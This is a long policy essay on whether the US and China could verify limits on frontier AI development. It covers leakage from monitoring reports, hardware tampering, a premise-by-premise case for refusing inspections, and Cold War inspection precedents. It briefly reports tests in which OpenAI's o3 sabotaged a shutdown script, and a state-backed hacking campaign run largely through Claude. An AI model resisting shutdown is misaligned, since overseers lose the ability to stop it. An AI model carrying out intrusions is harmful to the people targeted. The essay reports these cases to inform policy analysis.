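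The Open Skies Treaty, which lets states make unarmed observation flights over one another's territory, is a simple example of verification that limits what the observer can learn. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that the observed state may inspect the aircraft before take-off to confirm that it carries only the agreed sensors, with the agreed resolution. The observed state can also supply the aircraft itself. It therefore knows the limits of what the cameras can record, but not what the other state's analysts will infer from the pictures.

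*FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving how a commercial AI service produced its answers, shows what such a specification could look like for software. It lists everything the proofs may reveal, including the length of the model's hidden reasoning, the dates of model updates and a public log of outages. It excludes a running count of requests, because a customer who checked the count twice could work out how busy the service had been in between.

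Daley also cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He considers the method useful, but not proof that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state. He writes that it is still conjecture whether monitoring of frontier computing can meet his requirement.

One of his own worries makes a good test. Suppose that the American company reports each week what share of its chips is training models, rounded to the nearest per cent. No single number gives much away, but 15 weeks of reports might look like this:

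| Weeks | Share of chips in training | What a rival could infer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 95% | One large run lasting 35 days |
| 6 | 20% | The run is over and testing has begun |
| 7–10 | 50% | Reinforcement learning on the new model |
| 11–15 | 95% | The next large run, ten weeks after the last one started |

China could now estimate when the next model would be ready, and would notice if the company abandoned a run early. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) finds a similar effect when AI systems argue a question under cross-examination. Even accurate transcripts can disclose a great deal as they accumulate. The paper's suggested remedies include shorter exchanges and less precise reporting.

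Both remedies would help. A weekly whole-number percentage has 101 possible values, so it reveals up to 6.7 bits of information, or about 87 bits over a 13-week quarter. A single yes or no at the end of the quarter reveals at most one bit, but it might arrive weeks after the company had finished a 35-day run and copied the model.

A better solution is to send the same short message at the same time every day, confirming that no job has passed the limit. The detailed records stay inside the sealed system. The message changes only if the company violates the limit, so China learns about a violation within a day without learning anything about the schedule.

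Interruptions are harder to handle. If the message fails to arrive whenever the company reorganises its cluster, the gaps will reveal the schedule again, but if China agrees to ignore gaps, the company can cheat during them. Fixed maintenance periods, which the company would have to observe whether it needed them or not, would solve most of this but leave some chips idle. A real breakdown would still require an explanation and perhaps a visit.

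The daily message therefore passes most of Daley's test, but only for what the monitoring system sends. China could still watch the site's power use and the company's hiring. Daley accepts that no safeguard in an agreement can control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources. A good filter would stop the reports from adding much to what those agencies already know.

### The objection from tampering

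All of this depends on hardware that one side may control. In the example, one American company designed the chips and another runs them, so Chinese officials could suspect that the signed records were false from the start. If a Chinese supplier made the monitoring devices, the Americans would worry that the devices collected more information than agreed. In a 2026 survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues, Ilhan and colleagues reviewed methods for checking a chip during design and manufacture and concluded that no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

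The two states could respond by making the devices together, from a published design and with observers from both sides in the factory. This is more realistic for a simple sensor than for an AI chip. Baker and colleagues want the designs of chips' security features to be openly published and heavily vetted, but they say it is still an open problem how to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches its design. Joint manufacture also would not help with the chips already in the cluster.

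Each side could take apart a random sample of the installed devices, which would make widespread tampering risky. If the company had altered the devices on a third of its chips, a sample of ten would very probably include an altered one. But opening a device helps only if the examiners can recognise tampering, and the survey gives reason to doubt that they can.

Using several independent checks protects against the failure of any one of them. If a cheat had a 40 per cent chance of fooling each of three checks, it would have about a 6 per cent chance of fooling all three. But more checks also produce more false alarms. If each check wrongly accused an honest company 5 per cent of the time, at least one of the three would do so about 14 per cent of the time. The checks must also be independent, because signed records and commitments could both be false if the same altered chip produced them.

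Cankaya and colleagues address this more directly by designing the system so that neither side has to trust the other's processors. Optical splitters, passive parts that divide a beam of light, send a copy of the signal to each side. The American company can see every hash that reaches China and confirm that nothing else does, while China can check the hashes against the traffic it later samples. Like the neutron instrument, which avoids digital electronics, the shared parts are simple enough for both sides to inspect.

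This is a stronger reply than joint manufacture because it doesn't require anyone to certify a complicated chip. But it makes physical security more important, since someone who could carry a drive out of the building or lay an unrecorded cable could bypass the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues assume that guards and cameras will prevent this, and leave it to others to work out how.

### Testing the tools together

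Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two early projects to build these systems. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is assembling a pilot that combines network taps with repeated calculations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. The team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including negative ones. Both descriptions come from the developers and give no detection rates. One rack holds dozens of chips, so even a successful pilot would not show whether the method works for 100,000.

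According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. American funding might produce good tools, but Chinese officials would have little reason to rely on tests that only Americans had run.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists worked together to measure nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping arms-control agreements along, and consider AI verification one of the safer subjects for rivals to research together. They also warn that a partner could plant a hidden weakness in anything the two sides build jointly. In another of their examples, the United States shared with the Soviet Union, in the early 1960s, the basic designs of devices that prevent the unauthorised use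 of nuclear weapons. It could do so because the early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons, which suggests that rivals can limit what they give away by sharing only simple designs.

Network splitters and power meters are simple in the same way, and the two countries could test them on old chips and openly published models. An American team might hide a training job in a small cluster while a Chinese team looked for it using only the agreed reports, and then the teams would swap roles. The searchers could also guess as much as possible about the work they had monitored, to measure how much information leaked.

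Daley proposes that the two sides agree in advance on what kind of cheating to test for, disclose who is paying for the tests, let independent groups repeat them, and publish the margins of error. If publishing the methods would help evaders, a panel that both governments trusted could keep them secret and release only the conclusions and the remaining uncertainty. Shih and colleagues also call for more testing with public authorities and companies before anyone chooses specific arrangements. Neither government has yet announced such tests.

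## The case for refusal by the leading state, premise by premise

Even if a verification system revealed nothing except compliance, the leading state might refuse it. Its government might expect to win the race, doubt the follower's promises whatever inspectors found, or face resistance from companies and agencies at home. The full case for refusal runs as follows:

1. A lead in frontier AI can become lasting dominance.
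2. Disclosure shortens the lead, by leaking methods or by showing the follower how far behind it is.
3. The leader has more to reveal than the follower and gets less in return.
4. The leader can watch the follower well enough without its help.
5. The follower would cheat, or would use a pause to catch up.
6. Inspection would burden private companies and classified work at home.

Therefore the leading state should refuse inspections and keep its lead.

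A leading state can decide to refuse without accepting every premise. If it is sure of winning outright, the prospect of lasting dominance may be reason enough. If it expects only a short lead, the case for refusal depends much more on what it would lose by disclosing information and whether the follower would cheat.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States and China want incompatible world orders and that a treaty would in practice bind only the United States. They say Washington should instead deny China chips and other inputs while developing AI as fast as it can. Many of their examples come from their survey of recent AI events, which the AI model Claude largely wrote, according to a note in the article.

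### Premise 1: a lead can become lasting dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that states with superintelligence would "wield complete dominance" over those without it. Katzke and Futerman, who quote him, explain that this would require a sudden jump in military capability, because with gradual progress rivals could keep up or stop the project in time. The new system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so that a nuclear-armed rival could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate.

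Even a short lead could matter if progress sped up enough. In the scenario behind *Agreements Have a Clock*, the leader takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half only three. A follower that stayed six months behind would be less than halfway there when the leader finished, whereas it would be two-thirds of the way there if progress were steady. These figures are assumptions, but they show that the significance of a lead measured in months depends on how fast progress is.

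The political scientist James Fearon doubts that any lead in AI would bring dominance over a nuclear power (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent of the population of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, and American superiority has not forced it to give them up. To escape this danger, a leader in AI would need either a strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear forces or a nearly perfect defence.

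Fearon considers both a disarming strike and an effective defence against nuclear weapons very unlikely. The strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried warheads at about the same time, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. The rival could make it harder by adding decoys. A defence would have to stop bombs smuggled in or carried by underwater drones, as well as those delivered by missile. He allows that the first state to use advanced AI on the battlefield might seize territory that is less vital, and that AI could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

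His argument is strong against the idea of conquest, but it doesn't rule out years of economic and technological advantage. Dodge and Hochberg's case needs only this weaker kind of lead. They cite estimates that Western control over the crucial inputs to AI has a half-life of five to ten years, which would make the lead long but not permanent. A government that accepts those estimates has a reason to protect its lead, but it can't assume that winning the race would end the competition.

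### Premise 2: disclosure shortens the lead

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND suggests that China might prefer to be a "fast follower" rather than try to reach superintelligence first, letting American companies do the exploring and then using the results more effectively. That strategy would make espionage a priority, and would make whatever Chinese inspectors learned in American laboratories especially valuable.

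Dodge and Hochberg cite "Atoms for Peace" as a warning. In that 1953 speech, President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes, and some of the technology and trained people later ended up in weapons programmes. This example counts more against bargains that offer the follower technology than against inspections, because Atoms for Peace shared technology deliberately.

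*Agreements Have a Clock* offers a way to estimate what leaks could cost. In its model the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning whatever it learns or copies from the leader. If the leader stops and the follower's own research continues at a constant speed, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

months. Here δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. Catching up takes longer than the original lag because there is less to copy as the gap closes. A follower that starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up would have a u of about 3.9 and a δ of about 13 per cent.

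The follower would catch up in about eight months if inspections doubled the rate of diffusion, and in about 30 months if the leader stopped diffusion completely. In this model, the leader therefore has a reason to fear inspections that leak methods, but a stronger reason to stop the leaks it already has. The starting figures come from a scenario, and nobody has measured how much of China's progress depends on American work.

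Some of the secrets may have leaked already. Katzke and Futerman point out that even the Manhattan Project lost key information to Soviet spies, and Dodge and Hochberg think that DeepSeek "almost certainly" used the outputs of Western models in training. If China already had most of the methods, inspections would reveal little new to it. But an American government would rarely know which ones China had, and Chinese engineers might learn from an inspector's report which stolen ideas had worked.

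The worry that inspections would show the follower how far behind it is seems less serious. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who also contributed to the collection, notes that companies and governments can already make informed estimates of each other's computing power. American companies also release models that anyone can test. But inspections would reveal much more if companies were keeping far better models for internal use, and the follower might respond by working harder, spying more or attacking.

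### Premise 3: the leader reveals more and gets less

Under equal inspection rules, Chinese inspectors might learn new methods from American laboratories, while American inspectors in China might see mainly methods that American companies already had. Daley argues that a leading state that expects its advantage to last has no reason to join even an agreement limited to advance warning.

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that a treaty would bind American companies more tightly than Chinese ones. American courts and regulators would enforce rules based on the treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore them. Dodge and Hochberg add that past treaties limited what the United States could learn about the restricted weapons, while a rival willing to break the rules kept learning.

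But the leader wants warning of a hidden project, evidence that Chinese laboratories can control their systems, and perhaps a lower risk of attack, rather than technical secrets. It could gain a lot from an inspection even if its engineers learned nothing. A fair comparison would weigh the methods that the United States might lose against these gains, not against Chinese methods.

Katzke and Futerman think states might not have to disclose much. They expect a superintelligence project to differ from most civilian AI work and to stand apart from the rest of the economy. States could also keep training clusters in separate locations from the computers that run military AI. This argument was plausible in 2024 for a separate government project, but it applies less well to commercial laboratories because their models have so many uses. Dodge and Hochberg note that the same model can write a legal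 brief and draft a phishing campaign.

The premise is therefore fairly convincing about technical secrets but not about the exchange as a whole. The United States may still get the worse of the deal, but only if it places little value on warning and reassurance.

### Premise 4: the leader can watch the follower unaided

Katzke and Futerman, who want an agreement, provide some of the best support for this premise. They write that a superintelligence project would require enormous data centres, which satellites could easily see. The companies that dominate chip production are also in the United States or in places friendly to it, so Washington can learn a lot about the supply of chips without admitting Chinese inspectors.

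A state that intends to race needs less information than one that is checking a treaty. It mainly wants to know whether its rival is gaining on it, whereas a treaty inspector might have to find one forbidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP among many legal ones. So the premise could hold even if Dodge and Hochberg are right that effective verification is nearly impossible.

The main weakness of outside monitoring is that satellite images don't show what the chips are doing or how good the algorithms are. Brundage adds, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that one country may control a data centre in another.

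Rivals can also watch the leading state from outside, just as it can watch them. Katzke and Futerman argue that China could follow electricity use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers closely enough to realise that the United States was near superintelligence. If they are right, refusing inspections would protect American methods but would not hide the project, and might itself alarm China.

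### Premise 5: the follower would cheat or catch up

Dodge and Hochberg believe that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat, and because it is behind and would benefit if everyone else slowed down. They point to its record on trade agreements, where in their view it has accepted the benefits and prevented others from enforcing its obligations. They also cite a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a few months after China's premier had proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of the work against about 30 targets, and had broken into roughly four.

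The campaign suggests that China will exploit American AI while calling for cooperation, but China broke no AI treaty by doing so. The older cases are also weaker evidence against verification than they first appear. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that other countries knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and lacked the will to respond, so that case shows the need for a credible response to violations. The Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention, but that treaty has no system for checking compliance, which is a reason for better monitoring.

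Monitoring may also deter cheating even if it often misses violations. A 50 per cent chance of timely detection was enough to remove the advantage of cheating in the earlier payoff example, and about 32 per cent is enough in the main example in *Agreements Have a Clock*. But at 32 per cent, a state that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 per cent of the time. If Dodge and Hochberg are right that China has already decided to cheat, the United States would need a system that caught violations reliably.

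Monitoring can also reduce the reward for cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much defecting first would improve a party's chance of winning the race. It concludes that a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable, because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead. This holds only if the checks survive attempts to defeat them.

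The fear that China would catch up is better founded, even if it kept every promise about training. *Agreements Have a Clock* considers a pause in which both states stop improving their models but computing power goes on growing. The gap in capability stays the same, but a follower that began cheating could close it faster and faster:

| When the follower starts cheating | Time it needs to reach the leader's paused model |
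|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 12 months |
| After one year | 8.6 months |
| After two years | 5.7 months |

The leader therefore has less time to detect and respond to a violation, and must pay for more intensive monitoring. After about 19 months in this example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the monitoring cost extends this limit to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

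The follower could overtake the leader's paused model and still lose the race. In the same example, suppose the follower cheats from the start of a 36-month pause and the leader never notices. The follower pulls ahead during the pause, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first, at about month 40. This is because the follower has nothing left to copy once it is ahead, and its own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's speed. Catching up would do lasting harm only if the follower could use its temporary advantage at once, or if its own research were stronger than assumed here.

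Dodge and Hochberg would prefer export controls, but they admit that enforcement is poor. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents found at least 11 organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Tighter controls might work better and would not require China's consent. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that a rival kept away from the frontier could feel threatened if advanced AI seemed likely to endanger its security or regime.

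### Premise 6: inspection burdens companies and classified work

Governments would sign the treaty, but AI laboratories, cloud providers, chip manufacturers and intelligence agencies would carry out much of it. Daley points out that each has its own secrets and incentives. Talks on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention failed partly because of disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls. AI companies could raise the same objections, and they matter much more to national policy than most pharmaceutical firms did.

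Commercial and military work also overlap. According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, the Pentagon has made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A foreign inspector checking a training run at one of these companies might come close to a classified project.

Refusal would not spare the companies from government intrusion, though. According to Katzke and Futerman, protecting a superintelligence project from foreign spies might require developers to disconnect computers from outside networks and submit their staff to intense surveillance. These measures would be expensive and could drive away good researchers. They would probably also concentrate the project in fewer places, where one attack could do more damage.

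American officials running such a system would at least be on the same side as the companies, so a company might accept a security officer from Washington but refuse an inspector from Beijing. Brundage suggests giving companies and states a reason to cooperate by making access to the next generation of chips, or to large cloud services, conditional on passing audits. That could offset some of the commercial burden, but it would do much less to persuade an intelligence agency that feared exposure.

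### Why the race could defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring dominance, and ask what would follow if every government knew it.

As under MAIM, a rival would then have good reason to attack the leader's project before it was finished, in the hope of keeping the war limited. The leader could avoid this danger if its rival did not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no need to race. It could try to hide the project, but the project's size would make that difficult. Or the rival might hold back because it expected to win, in which case the race would be too close to leave time for safety. The leader would also lose its lead if spies could steal its work, yet preventing theft would give the rival more reason to use force.

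Mueller is less sure that China would attack. A fast follower would want American laboratories to keep producing ideas, and American nuclear and conventional forces should discourage a large strike. The American AI industry is also too big for a few small attacks to cripple. He is more worried about covert sabotage, since the United States might not know whom to punish. On this view, a leading state that refuses faces a serious risk of repeated interference and a smaller risk of major war, though nobody has enough evidence to estimate either reliably.

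The risk of losing control of AI is harder for supporters of refusal to answer. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI system able to defeat every army would be the worst possible system to lose control of. It would also probably have to improve very quickly to stay ahead of all its rivals, leaving little time to develop new safeguards. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes the same link between advantage and danger. In its scenario, full-speed development carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and three-quarters of the accumulated hazard falls in the last three months, when progress is fastest and a lead is worth most.

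Dodge and Hochberg take part of this danger seriously. They cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 when the researchers had explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. These tests were contrived, but Dodge and Hochberg conclude that AI systems are acquiring, in lay terms, "a mind of their own". The biggest gap in their argument is that they recommend developing AI as quickly as possible without explaining how the United States would keep such systems under control.

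Winning the race could also damage the winner's own political system. Whoever controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, and a secret, hurried project would allow little oversight. Katzke and Futerman count this as a reason for the United States not to race, though a leader who expected to control the superintelligence might disagree.

One of their examples shows how much the argument depends on China. In it, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it regards the two outcomes as equally bad. A government concerned only with national survival would build its own. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent would reverse that decision. The dangers of racing therefore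 make verification more valuable, but they do not remove the need for it.

Katzke and Futerman also give illustrative payoffs for two states:

- mutual restraint is worth 10 to each
- racing while the other holds back is worth 2
- a mutual race is worth 1 to each
- holding back while the other races is worth nothing

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that the other will do the same. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the threshold would rise to 50 per cent. Much of the disagreement over refusal is about the value of racing alone, because people who expect the winner to survive and benefit would put it far above 2.

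Dodge and Hochberg can avoid some of this criticism because their argument does not depend on AI bringing complete dominance. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. But a leading state that makes this more modest claim also has less to lose from an agreement that covers only superintelligence, because it could keep its advantage in ordinary AI and in chips.

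### A promise the leader may be unable to make

The follower's promises are in doubt, but the leader may also be unable to convince anyone that it won't exploit its lead later. If the United States and China agreed to freeze the American lead at six months, inspectors could confirm that neither was training a forbidden model, but they could not tell China what a future American president would do with that lead.

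*Demonstrating Restraint* identifies two reasons to doubt US promises. The "power shift" problem is that a much stronger United States might no longer care about the penalties that keep its promises credible today. The "type shift" problem is that governments and their aims change, and power may make a restrained leader more aggressive.

Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 50 by using a decisive advantage against its rival. A public promise not to do so would do little to deter it if breaking the promise meant losing only 10 in reputation. Spending 5 now on a visible gesture of goodwill doesn't help either, since the money is gone whatever the leader does later. An aggressive leader may even be more willing to make the gesture, because it has more to gain from avoiding an early attack. If the leader instead placed assets worth 60 in escrow, to be forfeited if it broke the promise, it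 would lose more than it gained by breaking it. But the escrow might stop being a deterrent after years of AI-driven growth, when assets that look enormous today might seem trivial.

The leader could also try to make exploitation technically impossible. Developers might write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. But users can often bypass a model's refusals, and anyone with the weights can remove them with a little further training. A model that refused to plan an attack might still help invent a new weapon or build a successor without the rule. China would also need proof that no other powerful model existed, and obtaining it would require the intrusive monitoring the leader wanted to avoid.

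Promises from the White House might not be enough, because foreign observers may not distinguish companies from the state. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the achievement as evidence of American national power. A promise would therefore have to cover what private laboratories build as well as what the armed forces do with it.

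Realistic uncertainty makes reassurance easier. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 per cent chance that decisive dominance is possible, a 40 per cent chance that the United States would achieve it if so, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then use it to threaten China's survival. Together these imply a 10 per cent risk of such a threat. If American commitments cut the last figure to 25 per cent, the overall risk falls to 5 per cent, which might be low enough to dissuade China from attacking. The commitments would not have to last for ever if China expected to catch up.

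Some American officials would see such assurances as concessions. *Demonstrating Restraint* replies that they are meant to protect the United States from a war, and that the country sometimes arranged its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory during the Cold War. But if China does not believe the assurances, it may keep preparing sabotage or insist on terms that remove the American lead. The United States would then get less from the agreement, which would make refusal look more attractive.

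### Racing or agreement: a worked comparison

A simple calculation shows how these judgements combine. Let r be the risk that a race ends in catastrophe and q the leader's chance of winning if it does not. Winning is worth 1, losing 0.1 and catastrophe nothing. The value of racing to the leader is then

(1 − r) × [q + 0.1 × (1 − q)]

An agreement is worth 0.6 minus 0.05 for the secrets it discloses, or 0.55. All these values are invented. The table shows the value of racing for several combinations of r and q, and the leader refuses the agreement wherever that value is above 0.55.

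| Risk of catastrophe | 50% chance of winning | 60% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 30% | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

A leader with a 70 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe refuses the agreement, because it values racing at 0.66 and the agreement at 0.55. It accepts if the risk rises to 30 per cent, which lowers the value of racing to 0.51, or if its chance of winning falls to 50 per cent, which lowers it to 0.50. If the other estimate stays fixed, the leader's choice changes at a risk of about 25 per cent or a chance of winning of about 57 per cent. Experts' estimates of both vary by more than the changes needed to reach these thresholds, so two well-informed officials could reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

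Better confidentiality would not always change the decision. If verification disclosed nothing, the agreement would be worth 0.60. A leader with a 60 per cent chance of winning values racing at 0.58, so it would accept the agreement instead of refusing, but the leader that values racing at 0.66 would still refuse. If inspectors exposed methods worth 0.2, the agreement would be worth 0.4, and the leader would refuse in all but one of the cases in the table.

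The calculation leaves out sabotage. If a successful attack would reduce the value of racing from 0.66 to 0.3, the leader should accept the agreement once the chance of such an attack passes about 30 per cent. The calculation also treats r and q as independent, although cutting safety tests could raise both. If cutting tests raised the chance of winning from 70 to 80 per cent but the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 25 per cent, racing would be worth 0.62 instead of 0.66. And if nuclear weapons limit what a winner can take, as Fearon expects, winning might be worth 0.7 and losing 0.3, which would reduce the value of racing to 0.52.

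Another simplification is that the agreement has the same value however strong the leader is. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, cooperation preserves each state's share of control. If the leader expects 90 per cent of control, cooperation is worth about 3.9 to it under that model's formulas, and a race about 2.0. A confident leader might therefore sign an agreement that froze its advantage. But the follower would have to accept permanent inferiority and believe that the leader would never exploit it.

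The leader could also refuse inspections and still slow down by itself. In the same scenario, the global risk of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both states race, 27 per cent after a 12-month mutual pause and 29 per cent after an American pause of the same length. These figures assume that whichever state finishes first can end the danger from both programmes. Without that assumption, even a 24-month mutual pause leaves a risk of 79 per cent. China would catch up after at most 12 months of an American pause, and the United States would then have to resume development or negotiate without its lead.

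## How states ahead and behind have answered inspection proposals since 1946

Four well-documented arms-control proposals give mixed support to the idea that a lead makes a state unwilling to show what it is doing. If the idea is right, we would expect leading states to have turned inspectors away and states that were behind to have invited them in.

| Proposal | State ahead | Who proposed it | Who refused | Main reason given |
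|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States, the only state with atomic bombs | United States | Soviet Union | It would preserve the American monopoly and remove the Soviet veto |
| Open Skies, 1955 | United States, in nuclear weapons and bombers | United States | Soviet Union | It was a cover for spying |
| "Anytime, anywhere" missile inspections, 1987 | United States in technology, Soviet Union in the number of missiles covered | United States | United States, once Moscow was ready to accept | A total ban needed less inspection |
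| Biological Weapons Convention protocol, 2001 | United States, in biotechnology and biodefence | Negotiating group of treaty members | United States | It would catch few cheats and expose secrets |

### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 an American government committee produced the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own all the world's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb. According to a history from the Y-12 National Security Complex, the committee did not think inspection and policing were good methods of control. Los Alamos National Laboratory writes that the committee also warned that an authority that only enforced rules would know too little to recognise new threats.

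Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the American plan at the United Nations, added penalties for violators and insisted that no state could use its Security Council veto to escape them. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the original report had deliberately avoided both subjects. The United States would give up its bombs only when the controls, introduced in stages, were working. Five days after Baruch's speech of 14 June, Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet plan that put the ban on atomic weapons first.

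The Soviet Union opposed the Baruch Plan in 1946 but added inspection to its own proposal. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* traces this change through documents from Stalin's papers. On 12 October, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that the delegation's position was weak because it appeared to oppose verification altogether. On 29 October, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov denounced the Baruch Plan as a device for maintaining the American monopoly. Nine days later, he asked Stalin to add permanent international control and special inspection bodies to the Soviet proposal, and Stalin agreed.

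The UN's atomic energy commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet delegate still objected to the loss of the veto, according to the New York Herald Tribune's account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Department of Energy's *international control* gives the other stated Soviet objection, that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, so it went no further, and the United States and the Soviet Union continued their weapons programmes.

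In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American weapons either. The recollection is late, but it fits what both governments did. If Gromyko was right, better terms on inspection would not have produced an agreement.

Even so, the order of the steps gave the Soviet Union, as the state behind, a reasonable objection. It would have to open its mines and laboratories and stop work on its own bomb before the United States disarmed in the last stage. If the plan had four stages and Moscow saw an 80 per cent chance of the United States completing each one, the chance of it completing all four would be only about 41 per cent.

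In June 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic inspection of declared atomic plants and special investigations of suspected violations. The United States and most other members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission considered this inadequate, partly because governments would still own the plants. Soviet diplomats could then complain that the United States had lost interest in inspection once the Soviet Union offered it.

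### Open Skies

By 1955 the United States had more than ten times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. At the Geneva summit on 21 July, President Eisenhower proposed that the two countries exchange blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, responded politely, but Nikita Khrushchev told Eisenhower after the session that the idea was a way of spying on the Soviet Union.

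Khrushchev had a point, because anyone could buy detailed maps of the United States and read about its bases in the newspapers, while American planners did not know where many Soviet military sites were. An equal exchange of photographs would therefore have given the United States much more new information, including the locations of targets. It would also have revealed that the Soviet bomber force was smaller than many Americans feared. A weak state can have as much reason to hide its forces as a strong one, as Britain did between the world wars.

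Eisenhower risked little by making the offer. He said later that he had been sure the Soviets would refuse, and the CIA was already developing the U-2 spy plane, which began photographing the Soviet Union without permission in July 1956. The offer could still have been sincere, since the United States would have benefited if Moscow had accepted.

In 1992, after the Cold War, more than two dozen states agreed to the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to fly observation flights over one another's territory. The United States left in 2020, accusing Russia of restricting flights over parts of its territory, and Russia left the following year.

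### The American retreat on missile inspections

It is harder to say which state was ahead during the talks on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the 1987 treaty and the United States destroyed 846, but the United States led in most military technology.

In March 1987 American negotiators proposed short-notice inspections wherever the other side might be hiding missiles. Some officials in Washington had expected Moscow to refuse, as it had refused intrusive inspections for decades. But under Mikhail Gorbachev the Soviet Union was willing to accept them if they also covered American territory, private factories and American bases in allied countries.

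Soviet inspectors could then have asked to enter an aerospace company's plant or an intelligence site that had nothing to do with the missiles. American intelligence agencies, military contractors and some allied governments disliked the prospect. Lawyers also questioned whether the US government could constitutionally let foreign officials search private property without a warrant.

In August the United States proposed a narrower system. It said publicly that verification had become simpler because both sides were now prepared to eliminate these missiles worldwide. That was partly true, but inspectors would still have had to find any hidden missile, and a cheating state would probably not have hidden one at a site listed in the treaty.

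The final treaty limited short-notice inspections mainly to listed sites. The United States therefore accepted a good deal of inspection and refused only the most intrusive kind, which it had proposed.

### The Biological Weapons Convention protocol

In 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add the compliance checks that the 1972 treaty lacks. By the spring of 2001 the chairman of the talks, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a complete draft. It would have required states to declare biodefence programmes and certain high-security laboratories, accept visits to randomly chosen sites and allow investigations of suspected violations.

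On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, even with changes. He said it would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put "national security and confidential business information at risk". The United States had the world's largest biotechnology industry and a large biodefence programme, so foreign visitors might have learned more at American sites than American visitors would have learned abroad.

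In September The New York Times revealed several secret American biodefence projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from equipment that anyone could buy. Officials told the newspaper that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. The government regarded the work as defensive and legal, but a foreign inspector might have disagreed.

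The complaint that the protocol would catch few cheats was also serious. A laboratory can use much of the same equipment for vaccines and weapons, and may be able to remove the evidence before a visit. Supporters of the protocol replied that American negotiators had pressed for weaker inspections and then complained that the result was weak. China, Iran and other states also objected to parts of the text, so the protocol might have failed even with American support.

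This case fits the claim about leaders better than the other three do. The leading state turned down inspections that many weaker states, including its European allies, were willing to accept, and secrecy was one of its reasons.
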